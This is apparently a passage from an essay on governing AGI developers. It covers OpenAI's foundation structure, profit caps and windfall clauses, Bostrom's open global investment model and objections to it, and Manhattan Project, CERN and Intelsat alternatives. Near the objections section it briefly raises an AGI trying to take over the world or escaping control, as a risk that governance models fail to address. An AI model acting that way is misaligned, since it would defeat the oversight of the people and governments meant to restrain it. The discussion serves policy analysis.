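The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI Group's directors. Its safety and security committee can also intervene more directly by ordering the company not to release a model, even one the company considers ready. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, did not sit on the Group's board.

To satisfy Delaware's attorney general, OpenAI also agreed that the Group's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding on safety and security. As written, this rule is stricter than Anthropic's duty to balance interests, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can enforce OpenAI's commitments. These officials don't own shares, and voters can remove them. But their offices have few AI experts, and they would probably learn of a dangerous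 release from news reports.

The overlap between the two boards weakens these powers, because people find it hard to reverse their own decisions. Someone who approved a launch date as a director of the Group might have to cancel it a month later as a director of the Foundation.

### Profit caps and windfall clauses

*Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) discusses Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's old profit cap. The trust restricts what investors can decide. The cap limited the first investors' gains to 100 times their investment, with any excess going to the nonprofit.

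A cap on returns can make investors more careful as they get close to it. Suppose a careful plan is certain to return 80 times their investment, while a reckless plan has an even chance of returning 400 times or nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 200 times on average, so investors who care only about average returns prefer it. With a cap of 100 times, it returns only 50 times on average, so they prefer the careful plan. But the cap doesn't affect gambles with payoffs below it, so the same investors would still choose an even chance of 20 times or nothing over a certain five times.

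A profit cap is weak because investors have the most reason to remove it just when it would start to change their behaviour. When OpenAI removed its cap, the Foundation, a charity, received the right to more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. This gives the Foundation part of the gains if the company is enormously successful, but it doesn't make a reckless plan less attractive to anyone.

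In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. For example, a company that promised 20% of its annual profits above $1 trillion, about 1% of world output, would owe $400 billion in a year when it earned $3 trillion. Making the promise costs companies little today, because none of them earns anything close to $1 trillion. But by the time the money was due, the company might be powerful enough to refuse to pay. The clause would also do little to reduce the pressure to race, since losing would be almost as bad for a company as it is without the clause.

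Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund already has them, so it doesn't rely on a promise to give later. The fund and a windfall clause would both make the rewards of AGI fairer if it went well, but neither gives anyone the power to stop a dangerous model.

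### Bostrom's open global investment model

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, companies would develop AGI, but their ownership would be spread around the world and governments would regulate them. He describes the present industry as an imperfect version of this model. He thinks the model is worth comparing with other options, but isn't sure it is the best one.

In his fullest example, a company called AGI Corp lists its shares in the United States. People anywhere could buy shares with one vote each. Shares with 10 or 1,000 votes might be reserved for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, and founders might get some of the shares with the most votes. Foreign governments could invest too, perhaps up to 20% per country. To give AGI Corp a big lead, governments could subsidise it, limit its competitors' access to chips and let it buy them.

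In another version, several companies compete, as they do now. Bostrom doesn't choose between the two versions. A single company could slow down without losing to a rival, but it would also have more power over everyone else. With several companies, one may refuse to build a harmful product, but another may build it anyway.

His first argument for the model is that property law is well tested. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts. International promises have been less reliable. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law.

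Property law makes nationalisation expensive but not impossible. Buying Anthropic at its share price on 4 December 2026 would have cost about $2.2 trillion, nearly a third of what the federal government spends in a year. Property law protects investors from the government, but it doesn't protect the public from the company. Private ownership still allows strict regulation, because American courts rarely make the government compensate a company for a safety rule that lowers its profits.

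The second argument is that wide ownership gives powerful people a reason to avoid conflict. A senator or a foreign prince with shares in AGI Corp would lose money if the government seized the company. A rival state with shares could receive profits and vote, which might make it a little less desperate to build AGI first. Bostrom doesn't expect this to end China's own projects.

The third is that governments could adopt the model quickly, because it builds on companies that already exist and doesn't threaten the people who run them. A new international organisation might take years to set up. If AGI is only a year or two away, this speed is a strong practical argument for the model, but it isn't evidence that the companies are safe.

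Bostrom also argues that the AGI Corp model creates two vetoes, because the company could decline to build something it thought too dangerous and the host government could forbid it. In a government project, only the government has a veto. The American government used this kind of power in June 2026, when it made Anthropic withdraw its two best AI models.

Suppose the company and the government would each stop 60% of dangerous steps. If their mistakes were independent, 16% of dangerous steps would get past both, compared with 40% past either one alone. But the government would get much of its information from the company, so both would often miss the same danger. Bostrom concedes that ordinary rule-making would be too slow if AI improved very fast. He suggests regular meetings with a government task force, or officials working inside the company.

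Some of Bostrom's protections for investors would weaken the government's veto. He suggests keeping data centres and copies of the models abroad so that the United States couldn't seize everything, but this would also make it harder to shut the company down in an emergency. He also suggests giving electronic keys to several foreign countries, so that American data centres would stop working if too many of them withheld their approval. Bostrom wants this to deter expropriation, but it could also make the world safer, because the same countries could use their keys to stop a reckless training run.

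### Would worldwide share ownership be more equal?

Bostrom points out that an American state project would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who aren't American from ownership and influence. This challenges the assumption, which many people make, that a government project would be fairer than a company.

Bostrom compares an American project with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If a fraction *p* of the population owns everything in equal shares, the coefficient is 1 − *p*. Americans make up about 4.2% of the world's population, so an American project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership scores between 0.90 and 0.92, which makes it slightly more equal by this measure.

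The ranking reverses if we compare how much the top 1% of the world's population would own. If all Americans had equal stakes in a state project, that 1% would own about 24% of it. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably an even larger share of its stocks. So share ownership would concentrate more wealth at the top, even though a state project would exclude more people.

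The Gini comparison also doesn't measure control. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, but neither had general votes. Seven founders together control 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic's listing let far more people own part of an AGI developer, as Bostrom wanted, but didn't give them the power to restrain it. He hopes votes as well as profits will be widely spread, but founders have rarely agreed to that.

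People too poor to buy shares would have to rely on others to hold shares for them. Bostrom suggests charities, pension funds and sovereign wealth funds, which invest a country's money. Axios reported in June 2026 that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a sovereign wealth fund for the United States. Bostrom adds that governments would tax AGI profits and spend the money on their citizens, which would spread the benefits further. But most of the tax on an American company would probably go to the United States. The Gini figures also don't show how AGI Corp would treat people who owned nothing.

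### Objections to Bostrom's model

When the paper appeared on the online forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the profit motive corrupts people. The commenter argued that companies can select, persuade or coerce staff into acting against the public interest, as the tobacco and fossil fuel industries did. Bostrom replied that government officials, university department heads and charity executives also misuse their positions, so critics need a reason to think companies are worse.

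This is a good reply about people who betray their own organisation. But tobacco executives mostly served their shareholders well, and caused harm by doing so. Bostrom relies on regulation, which his model allows, to guard against this kind of harm. He also said that the choice might come down to how much one trusts the particular people likely to run a company or a government project. This is a problem for anyone who prefers companies because their motives are supposed to make character less important.

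Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about the dangers of AI, also objected that Bostrom's model would legitimise giving founders and early investors a huge reward for making the world more dangerous. Dai had declined to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid adding to the risk of extinction. Anthropic was worth about 1,750 times as much after its first day of trading, though later share sales would have diluted an early stake.

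Bostrom answered that society should be reluctant to confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules, and that moral praise and blame might be better responses. He added that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, for example with an extra 10% on gains above $1 trillion. None of Anthropic's founders would pay that tax, since each owned shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. His reply is reasonable for money people have already made, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about incentives, because people deciding today whether to start another lab can see how much the last founders made.

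Another commenter noted that the model doesn't address a company that uses AGI to take over the world, or an AGI that tries to do so on its own. Bostrom agreed that it doesn't particularly address the second case, and said that every governance model has this problem. The host government could watch for a company trying to seize power, and a government lab might try the same thing. His model may therefore be no worse than the alternatives, but two vetoes are little use against an AI that has already escaped. He says that people who want to stop AGI altogether should look for a different proposal.

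The model also depends on where the company is. A commenter pointed out that China has weaker protections for investors and more political interference in companies. Bostrom replied that this makes a Chinese version less likely rather than less desirable. If the leading lab is Chinese, though, the model may lack the advantage of well-tested property law.

The model's main attraction also creates a more troubling problem, because a stake large enough to make a senator or a government oppose nationalisation would also give them a reason to oppose a long safety pause. One commenter warned that investing in a lab gives people a financial reason not to criticise it or support rules that would hurt it. If half the legislature owned shares in AGI Corp, the government would still have its veto, but fewer people would want to use it.

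### A Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat for AGI

Supporters of public ownership want the people in charge of AGI to answer to voters, who could remove them, instead of to investors. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Supporters also argue that a government could protect models from foreign spies better than a start-up can, and that it could merge the American labs to stop them racing each other.

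Accountability requires voters or their representatives to know what is happening. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and they were told very little. An AGI project would have similar reasons for secrecy. It could also give the government machines that do the work of police, soldiers and intelligence analysts, so a president who wanted to stay in power would need fewer people's help. Giving the president the sole power to say no is safe only if the president can be trusted.

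Merging American labs might also provoke other countries. A government could reassure them by recruiting scientists from around the world and promising to use AGI only for certain purposes. But American officials have talked mostly about staying ahead of China. Rival states can also sabotage each other's projects, which companies do much less often. In the race model, having fewer competitors roughly offset the greater hostility between them, so the argument about racing doesn't clearly favour either side.

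The United States could afford a national project, but most other governments could not. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and Anthropic's commitments for a single year are about twice that.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is a model for an AGI project shared by several countries. Twelve countries founded it in 1954. Its members contribute according to their national income, and each has one vote on the council. Supporters of a CERN for AGI hope that no single country could use such a project against the others. People outside the United States would have much more say in it than in an American project.

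The council of an AGI project modelled on CERN would also be slow. CERN's usually meets four times a year, and a dangerous model might require a decision sooner. Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from many countries could keep its models secret. CERN's annual budget of about $1.5 billion is about 2% of what Anthropic owes in a year, so an AGI version would need far more money. Unless governments also banned other AGI projects, it would be one more competitor.

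Intelsat, which built a worldwide satellite network, is closer to a business, and Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar proposed it as a model for AGI in 2025. Eleven countries set it up in 1964, and members had votes roughly in proportion to their investment and use. The United States began with about 61% of Intelsat but gradually gave up its dominance. An American government that would refuse to join an equal partnership might accept a similar arrangement.

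Bostrom thinks some countries might find such a project more legitimate than an American company, and they might also pay less American tax on their share of the profits. But it would need a treaty, and Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union and its allies from building their own network, Intersputnik. An Intelsat for AGI would also give its members a financial reason to launch AGI, so it is a poor choice for people who oppose Bostrom's model because they distrust profit. It is a reasonable choice for people who mainly object to private founders having so much power.

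### Which design suits which belief

The table matches each belief about motives with the design that best fits it. Someone unsure which belief is right could combine designs, for example by giving a foundation control of a widely owned company and requiring the company to get a government licence for dangerous training runs.

| Belief about motives | Design that suits it | Who can say no | Main weakness |
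|---|---|---|---|
| Profit-seekers are the easiest to restrain | Widely owned companies under strict rules | The company and its host government | Shareholders may weaken the rules |
| Good intentions last if investors can't overrule them | A trust or foundation that controls a company | Trustees or foundation directors | They depend on the company's staff for information |
| Large fortunes corrupt people, but elected officials are accountable | A national project | The government | Secrecy and concentrated power |
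| No single company or country deserves this much trust | An international project | A council of states | Slow decisions, and rivals may stay outside |
| Nobody's motives would make AGI safe | No AGI developer at all | Governments that enforce a ban | It fails if one capable country refuses |
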